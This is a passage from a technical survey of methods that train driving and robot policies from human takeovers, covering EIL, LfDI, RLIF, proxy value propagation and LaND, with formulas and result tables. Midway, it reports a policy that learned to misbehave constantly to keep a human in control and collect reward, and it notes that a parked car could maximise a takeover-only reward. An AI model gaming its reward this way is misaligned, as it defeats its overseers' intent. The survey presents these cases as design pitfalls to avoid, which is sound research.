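Training penalises each broken constraint by the amount of the violation. With B = 0, a step in the first group with a cost of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss, and a step in the second group with a cost of −0.2 adds 0.2. Spencer and colleagues treat Q as a value function. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the paper, explains that Q is not one in the usual sense, because it does not have to equal a discounted sum of future costs. No discount factor carries the penalty back to earlier steps, so where the penalty falls depends heavily on the window.

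The window was 15 steps, which is how far ahead the car's planner looked. The car usually reached a bad state after planning towards it for that long, and human reaction time was much shorter. A different planner would need a different window, even with the same driver.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn to take a sharp right turn in a corridor. At each step, the car chose among 64 short paths, using features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A method that copied complete human demonstrations still led to collisions after 1,680 steps of demonstration.

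| | EIL | HG-DAgger | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps driven by the human before collisions stopped | 311 | 223 | – |
| Total steps before collisions stopped | 1,120 | 560 | – |
| Jerkiness of the steering | 0.0135 | 0.0217 | 0.0114 |
| Mean distance to obstacles (m) | 0.396 | 0.437 | 0.675 |

On the real car, HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner than EIL, but it weaved because its data consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries. EIL drove more smoothly because it had also learned from the uneventful stretches. In simulation, EIL needed less data than HG-DAgger, so the real-car results support only part of the case for EIL. The human supervisor was also told to be as consistent as possible.

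The 2021 paper also tests an inconsistent supervisor. In a simulated racing game, the supervisor was a program that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations, so it labelled some bad states as good and some good ones as bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

A driver who reacts late causes a more systematic error. If the takeover comes 40 steps after the mistake and the window covers only the 15 steps before the takeover, the mistake falls outside the window and EIL trains the car as if it were good driving. A 40-step window would fix this, but it would also mark 30 steps of good driving as bad when a driver reacts after 10 steps.

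Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, soften the edge of the window by making the penalty shrink with distance from the takeover:

new reward = old reward − λρⁱ, for i = 0, 1, …, I − 1,

where i counts back from the last step before the takeover. With λ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and a window of three steps, the penalties are 1, 0.8 and 0.64. They apply it only to the first few takeovers of each attempt, so that a run with many takeovers doesn't drown out the reward for success. In their tests on a robot arm, this substantially improved training efficiency. A mistake outside the window still gets no direct penalty, but ordinary discounting can carry some of the penalty back to it.

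Engineers can also move the driver's correction instead of the penalty. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, where they extended pedal corrections back in time by at most three seconds.

### Asking how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues let the delay differ from one takeover to the next. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that the driver adds up how badly the car has driven over the last w steps and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold α:

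c\*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c\*(s_t, a_t) > α

Here c\* is the cost the driver attaches to each step, and α is the takeover threshold. Suppose w is 30 and each step of the drift has a cost of 0.1. A driver with a threshold of 0.5 takes over at the sixth step, and one with a threshold of 2 at the 21st. A driver with a threshold of 4 never takes over, because the 31 steps in the sum add up to only 3.1. All three would take over immediately if a single step had a cost of 5.

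Engineers cannot observe the threshold, so Zhu and colleagues ask for it. After a takeover, or once all the driving is over, the supervisor gives one of four grades:

1. The car made a minor mistake, such as slowing slightly.
2. It made a serious mistake that would have led to a crash within ten steps, slowed substantially, or missed a clear chance to complete the task.
3. It was about to crash or leave the road unless someone acted immediately.
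4. It had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to prevent it.

The grades allow some comparisons between segments of driving. If one segment ended in a takeover at threshold 3, its total cost was above 3. If another passed without a takeover at threshold 2, its cost was at most 2, so the first segment was worse. But if an attentive supervisor stopped one segment at threshold 1 and a distracted one let another pass at threshold 3, either segment could be worse, because the first cost is only known to be above 1 and the second to be at most 3.

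LfDI fits a cost model to these comparisons. If the model gives two segments total costs Cᵢ and Cⱼ, the probability that the first is worse is

e^(Cᵢ) / (e^(Cᵢ) + e^(Cⱼ)).

If two segments have total costs of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% probability of being the worse one. Training adjusts the costs of individual steps to raise this probability for the segment known to be worse. Each comparison uses only the totals, so it doesn't show which step was the mistake. But steps that also appear in uneventful segments need a low cost, so over many comparisons the steps that mostly precede takeovers should end up with most of the cost.

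These comparisons leave too much undetermined, including the cost of an ordinary small error. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second loss, called the noisy-expert loss. They change one of the supervisor's actions by a random amount ε and train the model to assign the changed action a cost equal to the size of ε. If the supervisor steered by 0.1 and the change adds 0.3, the target cost is 0.3. The final policy learns to keep the predicted cost low everywhere and to copy the supervisor wherever the supervisor drove.

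They tested this with human supervisors on a simulated four-lane highway. A run ended early if the car hit another vehicle or left the road.

| Method | Termination rate | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 928 |
| LfDI with noisy delay labels | 0.58 | 706 |
| LfDI without the noisy-expert loss | 0.99 | 381 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 510 |
| EIL | 1.00 | 130 |

For the noisy labels, Zhu and colleagues used the threshold they had asked supervisors to aim for instead of the supervisors' grades. This raised the termination rate by 24 percentage points, although LfDI still did better than HG-DAgger. The noisy-expert loss matters even more, but the low termination rate also depends on the comparisons, since a method that used the loss without them had a rate of 0.84.

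A badly chosen window does not fully explain the result for EIL. Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps, and for the comparison they marked driving as good only if it came more than 30 steps before a takeover. Marking everything within 30 steps as bad also worked poorly, presumably because the window included acceptable driving as well as the mistake.

LfDI's lead was much smaller elsewhere. At a roundabout, its termination rate was 0.24, against 0.30 for EIL and 0.36 for HG-DAgger. At an intersection, the rates were 0.40 for LfDI, 0.44 for EIL and 0.45 for HG-DAgger, and HG-DAgger completed the turn about as often as LfDI. The highway supervisors took over more than 2,200 times, far more than in the other two settings, and LfDI needs many takeovers to compare.

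The simulator is also simple, with a two-dimensional view of the road from above and a car that controls only acceleration and steering. Other vehicles follow such basic rules that they sometimes crash into each other and block the intersection, so even an expert cannot always get through. The experimenters also raised the target threshold as the policy improved, so they caused part of the delay themselves. The supervisors sat at a screen, in no danger, and had agreed to grade their own lateness. Many customers would probably not grade theirs carefully, judging by how some Tesla drivers answered the 2026 menu of reasons.

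A fleet operator might be able to estimate the grade without asking for it. The second and third grades depend largely on how close the car was to a crash, and datasets like ADAS-TO contain enough data to calculate the time to collision. Zhu and colleagues leave automatic estimates of delay to future work. An estimate based on time to collision would work better for a lorry ahead than for a missed turning, where no collision is imminent.

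### Choosing a method

| Method | Where the penalty goes | Information needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | On every step in a set period before the takeover | A typical delay, and how far ahead the car plans | Treats prompt and late drivers alike |
| Discounting | On all earlier steps, shrinking with distance | The time of the takeover, and many similar situations with different outcomes | Distant mistakes carry little, or good driving carries too much |
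| Delay labels | On steps that mostly precede takeovers, after comparing segments | A grade for each takeover, the driver's usual threshold, and examples of good actions | Depends on honest grades and many takeovers |
| Return distributions | On the step before the takeover, with the range of later outcomes kept | Repeated experience of similar actions, and a choice of how cautious to be | Does not identify the mistake, and can make the policy timid |

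None of these experiments compares all four methods on the same driving data. Engineers can also combine them. GAINS uses discounting, and Res-HIL uses it together with a window. Discounting is the easiest to apply to an existing log because it needs no new labels, but the log may contain few situations similar enough to show where the mistake was. For a rare event such as a lorry parked half on the kerb, a window or a delay label is probably more useful.

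A company could choose the length of its window by repeating the replay test with its own recordings. It would show drivers clips that end before a real takeover and ask when they would have acted. A fixed window would probably be enough if most answers fell within half a second of each other. If the answers spread over three seconds, a fixed window would either miss many mistakes or penalise a lot of good driving.

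## Using the takeover itself as the penalty

The simplest way to train on takeovers is to penalize them directly in the reward. The penalty appears in the data only where a driver took control, because these methods don't fit a model of what drivers dislike. Some of them also reward progress, while others rely on the driver to take over when the car is too slow.

### Lane keeping on 250 metres of road

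In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a Renault Twizy, a small electric car, to stay in its lane on a private road. It was the first full-size car to learn this with deep reinforcement learning, which represents the policy and its values with neural networks. The inputs were images from one camera and the car's speed and steering angle. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. When the car left the lane and could not recover, the safety driver took over and the episode, meaning one training run, ended. The car received no reward after that, so the penalty for a takeover was the reward it would have received by driving on.

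Without discounting, the value of a situation would be the average distance the car covers before the next takeover. Kendall and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which greatly reduces the effect of later takeovers on the value. At constant speed, a takeover 15 steps away lowers the value by 21%, and one 50 steps away lowers it by only 0.5%. This short horizon was enough for lane keeping at up to 10 km/h.

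The learning algorithm added random noise to the car's actions so that the car would try different ones. After each takeover, the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane while the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds updating the networks. If a takeover was unrelated to the car's driving, for example because someone else wanted to use the road, the driver could give an "undo" command, which discarded the episode and restored the networks to their earlier state. This filters out irrelevant takeovers very well, but it requires a driver who knows what the experiment is for.

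| Policy | Training episodes | Training time | Disengagements in the test | Metres per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | 34 | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | 11 | 22.7 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 37 minutes | 1 | 143.2 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 15 minutes | 0 | – |

These are the best results for each version, tested on the road it had trained on. They show that a car can learn from takeovers to keep its lane within minutes, but not how well the method works elsewhere. Kendall and colleagues also pointed out that the signal weakens as the car improves, because takeovers become rarer.

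### Why the reward needs a progress term

If the reward is −1 for each takeover and 0 otherwise, a parked car scores 0, the maximum, as long as nobody takes over to get it moving. Any car that drives risks a lower score. If the reward also includes 0.01 for each metre driven, a car that drives a kilometre with one takeover scores 1,000 × 0.01 − 1 = 9, and the parked car still scores 0.

The reward of 0.01 per metre also determines how heavily a takeover counts, since one takeover cancels the reward for 100 metres of driving. A car that needs a takeover every 50 metres scores −0.5 for each of those stretches, so it would still score higher by parking. If the reward were 1 per metre, a kilometre would score 999 with one takeover and 1,000 without, and the difference would barely affect training. Engineers have to choose this value themselves, so they still face some of the problems of a handwritten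 reward.

Penalizing time also discourages idling. In tests on real robots, Zhang and colleagues penalized takeovers, rewarded success, and subtracted 0.05 for every step with neither, so 20 idle steps reduced the total reward as much as one takeover. The remaining option is to rely on the supervisor to take over when the machine does nothing useful.

### RLIF: a penalty on the step before the takeover

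Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, rely on the supervisor in this way and use no progress term. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts while a person watches. The person can take over at any time, act for a few steps and hand back control.
2. If the person takes over at step t, the policy's action at step t − 1 gets a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0.
3. All the steps go into a stored dataset, including those in which the person acted. The dataset can start with some demonstrations.
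4. An off-policy algorithm trains the policy on the whole dataset.

The algorithm, called RLPD, moves its estimate of each value Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. In the lorry example, the last step before the driver brakes has a target of −1, if we ignore everything after the takeover. The earlier steps of the drift inherit a discounted penalty, although only one step carries a label. The policy then shifts towards the actions with higher values.

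The definition of a′ makes old drives usable. If the latest policy would steer out at s′, the algorithm uses the value of steering out, even though the recorded car kept drifting. The step before s′ then no longer inherits the penalty.

### When the simulated expert takes over

For most of their tests, Luo and colleagues replaced the person with a program. It takes over with a probability that depends on how good the policy's action is:

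P(takeover | s) = β if Q_ref(s, a_exp) > Q_ref(s, a) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

Here, a is the policy's action, a_exp is what the expert would do, and Q_ref is the value function the expert uses to judge both. The takeover threshold δ is large for a tolerant expert. Luo and colleagues typically set β to 0.95, so the expert misses 5% of bad actions and interrupts 5% of acceptable ones.

In practice, the takeover threshold was a ratio of the action's value to the expert's, usually about 0.97, instead of a fixed margin. If the expert's action is worth 100, an action worth 96 leads to a takeover with probability 0.95, and one worth 98 with probability 0.05.

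RLIF relies on the expert's judgement rather than their driving skill. A mediocre driver can still notice that the car is too close to a lorry. But the takeovers must come when the driving is bad, because they are the method's only source of information about the task, apart from any demonstrations in the starting data.

### The performance bound

Luo and colleagues proved a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

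V\* − V_RLIF ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

All these values use the true reward for the task, which is not available to the learner. V\* is the value of the best policy, V_ref that of the reference policy behind the expert's judgement, and V_exp that of the expert's own actions. ε is how often the learned policy's actions differ from the reference policy's or from the expert's, whichever is larger. The learned policy therefore falls short of the best policy by at most as much as the better of the reference policy and the expert does, plus an allowance for mistakes too small to provoke a takeover.

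For a method that copies the expert, the same analysis gives a bound with V\* − V_exp in place of the minimum. Suppose the best policy scores 100, the reference policy 95 and the expert 60, with δ = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99. The allowance is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 10. RLIF then falls short of the best policy by at most 5 + 10 = 15, and copying the expert falls short by at most 40 + 10 = 50. These are worst-case guarantees, so they do not show that RLIF will do better on any particular task.

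The proof assumes that training has found the best policy for the takeover reward, that the expert judges correctly more than half the time, and that the expert's own actions would not provoke takeovers. The last assumption is problematic when the expert acts much worse than they judge, because in the proof the policy must also come close to the reference policy's action to avoid a takeover. In the formula used for the experiments, the policy only has to come close to the expert's action, so one that copied a poor expert exactly would provoke only the 5% of mistaken takeovers. The penalty alone would do little to improve that policy further.

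In a grid of 36 squares, where Luo and colleagues could calculate values exactly, RLIF learned the best route from takeovers alone. Its values differed from the true ones, but it chose the right moves along the route.

### Results with good and poor experts

Luo and colleagues then tested RLIF on three harder simulated tasks: a robotic hand turning a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. They trained experts of different quality for each task. As a control, they ran RLIF with takeovers at random times. The pen scores are success rates, and the walker and hopper scores are scaled so that a strong reference expert scores 100.

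| Task | Expert's level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | about 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | about 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

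HG-DAgger copies the expert's corrections, so its score drops when the expert is weaker. RLIF's score hardly changes with the expert's level on the walker and the hopper. HG-DAgger can still do well if the expert is excellent and controls most of the steps. It scored 113 on the walker when the best expert took over at random times and controlled 85% of the steps.

The control shows how much the timing of the takeovers contributes. Averaged over the three experts, random timing reduced the pen score from 78 to 35 and the walker score from 104 to 67, but the hopper score only from 109 to 91. Random takeovers contain no information about which actions were bad, so much of the hopper result must come from something other than the timing of the takeovers.

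One likely source is the starting data, which for the hopper consisted of 50 runs from an expert dataset, all with a reward of 0. A policy that only copied demonstrations scored 65. The takeovers are another possible source. In the random conditions, the expert controlled between 30% and 85% of the steps, and the −1 fell only on the policy's actions. Even badly timed penalties therefore make the expert's way of acting look better on average.

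A fleet's logs have the same bias, because the human's driving never receives a penalty. If a car improves after training on takeovers, part of the improvement may come from the examples of human driving in the dataset. Engineers could check this by shuffling the takeover times and retraining.

Luo and colleagues also varied how well the expert judged when to intervene. With the weakest walker expert, RLIF scored 103 when this judgement was excellent, 67 when it was moderate and 34 when it was poor. With the best expert, the scores were 109, 86 and 79, so skilled corrections only partly made up for bad timing.

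Pronovost and colleagues similarly found that their version of RLIF, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, had its largest advantage when the starting policy was good and a high threshold made the takeovers less informative. A production car is probably closer to these conditions than to those in Luo's experiments, since it already drives well and its drivers tolerate small faults.

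### RLIF with a human supervisor

Real people supervised a robot arm in two further tasks. In the first, the arm had to push a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, using only camera images. In the second, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. The operator took control by touching a 3D mouse. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, with ten decisions a second, and training started from five imperfect demonstrations.

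The arm inserted the peg in all 20 test attempts after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets. It unfolded the cloth in 95% of attempts after seven rounds. These results show that an operator can time real takeovers well enough for the method to work. But an operator who watches five-second attempts and knows what counts as success has a much easier job than a driver on a long commute. Luo and colleagues did not report a control with random takeovers for the arm, so it's unclear how much the five demonstrations and the operator's corrections contributed.

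### Ending the ride when small annoyances add up

RLIF's expert judges one action at a time, but a passenger may also take over after several small annoyances. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, assume that each action has a hidden cost and that an observer adds these costs up. If the total is C, the observer ends the ride at the current step with probability

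1 / (1 + e^(b − C)),

where b is the observer's patience. With b = 4, the probability is 1.8% when the total cost is 0, 50% when it is 4 and 88% when it is 6. This is a softer version of the threshold in the method of Zhu and colleagues. Costs can be negative, so good driving can make up for an earlier mistake.

This method is on the edge of this family because it fits a model of the hidden cost. It learns from every step, since the observer's decision to let the ride continue is also evidence. Training raises the predicted probability of the ride ending at steps where it ended and lowers it at the others. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved, for the version they analysed mathematically, that the error for a given situation and action shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so four times as many visits roughly halve it.

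The policy receives the estimated total cost as an extra input, so it can drive more gently when the passenger is close to giving up. The probability that the ride will continue, which depends on this total, replaces the fixed discount factor. At a total of 0, the next situation's value counts for 98%, and at a total of 4 it counts for half. Nobody has to set a penalty, because when a ride ends, the car loses exactly the reward it would have collected had the ride continued.

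Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game in which the car earns reward for overtaking on a five-lane road. Five people watched recordings of policies that ranged from random to expert, and ended the ride in situations of "continual discomfort". A model trained on 512 of these decisions then simulated the passenger in the game.

| Method | Reward with the simulated human passenger |
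|---|---|
| Ignores why rides end | 4.9 ± 1.5 |
| Constant penalty when a ride ends | 7.4 ± 1.7 |
| Learned cost and changing discount factor | 8.3 ± 1.3 |
| The same, with an extra penalty for the learned cost | 11.8 ± 1.5 |
| Learned cost without the changing discount factor | 5.9 ± 0.7 |

The constant penalty gave most of the basic method's gain, and the difference between them is smaller than the margins of error. Adding the learned cost as a penalty helped much more in this version of the game, but it reduced the score from 8.7 to 6.0 in another version, where the passenger disliked the car driving over coins. The method was fairly robust to a wrong assumption about how long the passenger remembers mistakes, scoring 7.2 when the assumed length was half the true one and 8.4 when it was twice as long.

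A simulated passenger, rather than a person, watched the policy as it learned. Its costs and patience stayed the same throughout, which makes the task easier than learning from someone who gets used to the car.

### Labelling values instead of rewards

Proxy value propagation skips the reward altogether. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use the fact that a car can go on computing its own action while the human drives. Each of these steps then has two actions for the same situation, the human's a_h and the car's a_n. The method sets their values directly, by minimising

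(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

If the driver steers round the lorry while the car would have gone straight on, steering gets a value close to +1 and going straight on gets a value close to −1. A second loss, applied to all stored steps whether or not a human was driving, moves Q(s, a) towards γ times the highest value in the next situation, with no reward added. This spreads these values to situations where nobody took over. The policy then chooses the action with the highest value.

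Peng and colleagues first considered using these labels as rewards. They could not use the −1, because the car never carried out the action a_n, so the log does not show what would have happened next. That left only the +1 for human actions. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned to misbehave constantly, because this kept the human in control and earned +1 at every step. RLIF avoids this problem by penalising an action that the policy did carry out.

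Labelling values limits the problem but may not remove it. The second loss can still raise the value of the drift, as a bonus for corrections would, because the drift leads to a situation where the human's action has a value of +1. Direct labels can correct this if the human also drives in situations like the start of the drift. This probably happened in Peng and colleagues' experiments, where people often drove more than a third of the time, but it is less likely in a fleet with rare takeovers.

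Peng and colleagues ran their main driving test in MetaDrive, a simulator with heavy traffic and obstacles, and measured success on roads that the policy had not seen. TD3 and SAC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, trained on the simulator's handwritten reward. Peng and colleagues built their own method on TD3.

| Method | Total training steps | Steps driven by a human | Crashes in training | Success rate |
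|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% |
| The same, without the second loss | 40,500 | 13,500 | 70 | 22% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | – | 1,740 | 70% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | – | 2,760 | 82% |

The second loss is essential because the labels alone cover too few situations. HG-DAgger had even fewer crashes, so the large reduction in crashes comes mostly from having a human supervisor. Peng and colleagues reported the best version of each policy and repeated the human experiments fewer times than the others, so small differences mean little.

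Half of every training batch came from steps when a human drove, so that the policy did not forget rare demonstrations, such as how to pull away at the start. Without this balance, success in CARLA, another driving simulator, fell from 73% to 33%. The policy's actions had no random noise, because people found a jittery car tiring to supervise. With noise, success in CARLA was only 20%.

The method assumes that the human's actions are good, which gives up one of RLIF's main advantages. If a driver brakes hard two metres from the lorry, the braking gets a value of +1. Peng and colleagues confirmed that poor demonstrations damage learning. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, adds that the method does not explicitly keep the policy close to human behaviour and therefore needs more human help than necessary.

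### A test on campus roads

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used proxy values to train a vehicle on the roads of Tianjin University. Its version estimates a mean and a spread for each value instead of a single number. The vehicle had to follow a route while avoiding pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. A driver could take over at any time with the steering wheel, the pedals or a switch.

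The policy received the vehicle's speed, its position and heading in the lane, 240 distances to nearby obstacles, the next 30 points on the route, and instructions such as "turn left", so it did not have to interpret camera images. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which is 2 hours and 47 minutes, although Li and colleagues describe it as about two hours.

| Training steps | What happened |
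|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | The vehicle drove almost randomly, and the driver took over often |
| 10,000 to 40,000 | Takeovers became less frequent, but the speed still went up and down |
| About 50,000 | Takeovers rose sharply when the vehicle met pedestrians, cyclists and traffic |
| About 60,000 | Takeovers fell again |
| 80,000 | The vehicle completed the route without a takeover |

In the tests afterwards, the vehicle completed the training route, stopping for a crossing pedestrian. On a second route that it had not trained on, it passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy intersection. Driving these routes is much more demanding than keeping a lane for 250 metres. But Li and colleagues did not report how many test runs they made on either route, and they tested no other method on the road. The experiment therefore shows that the approach can work, but not whether it works better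 than the alternatives.

They did compare methods in MetaDrive. Their version succeeded in 83% of test runs and the original in 80%, a difference within the margins of error. Their version crashed about half as often, with 0.31 crashes per run against 0.65. HG-DAgger succeeded in 30% of runs, compared with 4.5% in the MetaDrive test by Peng and colleagues. The two tests differed, but a gap that large is a reason to be careful with comparisons that depend on one team's implementation of a rival method.

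### New errors avoided, old labels kept

Without a fitted reward model, no r₁ can wrongly score a new manoeuvre as faultless. If π₂ pulls out to pass the lorry and the driver takes over because of an oncoming van, the penalty enters the data immediately. The value network can still overestimate a manoeuvre it has rarely seen, but supervised driving can correct the error.

That correction depends on frequent takeovers. In Kendall and colleagues' experiment, a car that only drove straight ahead needed one every 22.7 metres. Waymo reported one disengagement per 19,234 miles in 2025, a rate more than a million times lower. At that rate, a single test car would need years to collect enough takeovers for most of these methods, so a company would have to combine data from many cars over many months.

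Combining months of data means keeping old labels. Suppose drivers took over on 30 of 100 recorded trips through a roundabout in spring. By autumn they are used to the car and take over on 5 of 100 trips, although it drives exactly the same way. A learner that uses all 200 trips estimates a takeover rate of 17.5%, which is 3.5 times the current rate. Deleting the spring data would fix this, but would also remove the evidence of any real faults that were recorded only in spring.

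RLIF recalculates its values for the current policy, so only the reward labels can go out of date. The labels would stay correct if drivers judged every action by a fixed standard, as the simulated expert does.

Proxy value propagation is more exposed to changes in the policy because it stores the values themselves. Suppose a driver once overrode π₁ for staying behind the lorry a little longer, because π₁ never managed to steer out in time from there. π₂ can steer out safely from the same position, but the stored label still gives staying behind the lorry a value of −1. Balanced batches can amplify this error. If a dataset holds 10,000 steps driven by a human and 90,000 driven by the car, they use each human step nine times as often as each car step.

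## Fitting a reward model to takeover records

A reward model fitted to takeovers can score actions that nobody has tried in a given situation. Suppose every recorded car drifted towards a parked lorry until the driver braked. The log then has no example of a car steering away two seconds earlier, but a model that has learned from takeovers near many parked vehicles can still estimate how likely a driver would be to object to that manoeuvre.

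RLIF's value network can also score an untried action, but its score depends on what the current policy does next. A reward model scores only the action, or a short sequence of actions, so engineers can use it in other software. A planner can use it to compare hundreds of candidate paths, and a simulator can use it in place of a driver's judgment for millions of steps. Expert Intervention Learning uses its fitted cost to choose among short paths, and Ren and colleagues' scoring model ranks paths that nobody drove.

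### LaND: forecasting takeovers on the pavement

In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) fitted a model of this kind for a small wheeled robot. A person followed the robot with a remote control and took over when it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so. The person then steered it back onto the pavement and switched autonomous mode on again. Every half metre, the robot saved an image from its wide-angle front camera, the commanded change of heading, and whether the person was in control.

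The method works as follows:

1. The model receives the current image and the next H planned changes of heading.
2. One neural network summarises the image. A second network processes the planned actions in order and gives, for each one, the probability that the person will have taken over by then.
3. Training compares each probability p with what happened. The cross-entropy loss is −log p if the person had taken over and −log(1 − p) if not, so a forecast of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss in the first case and 2.30 in the second.
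4. In each training batch, half the sequences end in a takeover and half contain none.
5. If a takeover comes before the sequence has reached H steps, the method fills the remaining steps with random actions from the dataset and labels them all as takeovers.
6. To drive, the robot searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total forecast. It carries out only the first action and then plans again.

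The padding in step 5 assumes that no action could have put the robot back in autonomous mode after the takeover. It lets the model train on images from just before a takeover, when fewer than H real steps remain. It also makes the robot delay a takeover when it finds no plan that avoids one, which gives it more chances to find such a plan when it plans again. For example, if H is 8 and a takeover is certain at the third step, the forecasts for steps 3 to 8 are all 1 and the total is 6. If the takeover is certain only at the eighth step, the total is 1, so the robot prefers the later takeover.

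The planner can also add a penalty for turning away from the desired route. The test pavements had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set this penalty to zero. This left the planner with no reward for progress, but it controlled only the heading, so it could not avoid takeovers by stopping.

The training data covered 17.4 km and six hours, with 1,926 takeovers in 34,800 records, or about one takeover every nine metres. Kahn and colleagues trained three methods on this data and tested them on 2.3 km of pavement not included in it.

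| Method | Metres per takeover |
|---|---|
| LaND | 87.5 |
| Copying the recorded actions | 13.4 |
| The algorithm of Kendall and colleagues | 2.0 |

A third of LaND's runs covered more than 50 metres, and one covered more than 400. No run by either of the other methods got past 50 metres.

The table is good evidence that forecasting takeovers can make use of poor driving data, but weaker evidence against the other two methods in general. Kendall's car had learned from its own fresh attempts, with random noise to make it try new actions. Here the same algorithm learned from a fixed log, in a version that Kahn and colleagues assembled from existing code because the original was not public. The copying method's training data excluded everything within two metres of a takeover, but most of what remained still came from robots that needed frequent help.

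Kahn and colleagues then ran one round of the training cycle. On another 1.3 km of new pavement, LaND averaged 101.2 metres per takeover. After they added the data from that run to the training set and fine-tuned the model, it averaged 218.3 metres on the same 1.3 km. These averages correspond to about 13 takeovers before fine-tuning and 6 after, so chance may explain part of the improvement. The fine-tuned model had also trained on images of that route, so the gain may be smaller on a new street.

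### Why the planned actions belong in the input

A model can also predict failures from the scene alone. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained one to predict how difficult a scene would be for a given driving model, so that the car could warn its driver early. They measured failure by how far the driving model's predictions differed from a human driver's actions.

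A forecast like this goes out of date when the policy changes. If π₁ drifts towards parked lorries, the model learns that parked lorries lead to failure. When π₂ replaces it and moves over in time, the model still forecasts a high chance of failure because the scene looks the same. LaND's forecast depends less on which policy is driving, because the planned actions are part of the input. It assigns a high probability of takeover to drifting towards the lorry and a low one to moving over, whichever policy proposes the action. Kahn and colleagues could therefore combine data from LaND and both rival methods.

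The policy still matters, because it determines which actions appear in the data. Kahn and colleagues consider LaND's own policy the ideal one for collecting data, because the takeovers then come from that policy's failures. A very good policy causes a different problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* that many strong driving planners propose mostly safe paths, so a model that learns to score those paths is trained on few examples near the boundary between good and bad. They created the missing examples by shifting recorded human paths sideways towards the edge of the road and forwards towards the vehicle ahead. They did not use takeovers, but a fleet whose cars rarely come close to anything would have the same gap in its data.

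### Rare takeovers and inflated scores

In LaND's data, 5.5% of the records were takeovers. If a production car needs one takeover per 1,000 km and averages 50 km/h, that is one every 20 hours, or one in 720,000 steps at ten decisions a second. A model that never predicts a takeover would then be right more than 99.999% of the time but useless. Collecting as many takeovers as LaND's dataset contains would take 1.9 million km of driving. A large fleet can cover that distance, but its takeovers would be spread over far more kinds of situation than a robot encounters on a pavement.

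Balanced batches make the model learn from the rare cases, but they also inflate its scores, because takeovers are much more common in training than on the road. If the balancing applies to single steps, and half of them are takeovers, the correction is

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × b/(1 − b),

where p is the raw score, b is the real share of steps with a takeover (the base rate), and p′ is the corrected probability. A raw score of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. At a base rate of 5.5%, the corrected odds are 4 × 0.055/0.945 = 0.23, which is a probability of 0.19.

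| Raw score | Base rate 5.5% | Base rate 1% | One step in 720,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.01 | 0.0000014 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.0000056 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.00014 |

LaND balances whole sequences and adds padded labels, so its scores would need a different correction. The base rate would be the share of sequences that contain a takeover, which is higher than 5.5%.

The correction never changes which action has the lowest score at a single step, but it can change which path has the lowest total over several steps. Suppose path A has raw scores of 0.8 and 0.1 at its two steps, and path B has 0.5 at both, so A has the lower total (0.9 against 1.0). At a base rate of 1%, the corrected totals are 0.040 for A and 0.020 for B, so a planner that uses the raw scores picks the path with twice the risk.

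The correction matters even more when the planner weighs takeovers against something else. If engineers decide that avoiding a takeover is worth a 100-second delay, a raw score of 0.8 justifies an 80-second detour. The corrected score at a base rate of 1% justifies only four seconds, so a car that used the raw scores would be far too cautious.

### What a takeover leaves unknown

Even with plenty of takeovers, a fitted model has little to go on. A takeover shows that the driving was bad enough for the driver to act, but not how bad it was. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, express this as a formula for the probability of a takeover:

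P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − Q̄(s) − c)

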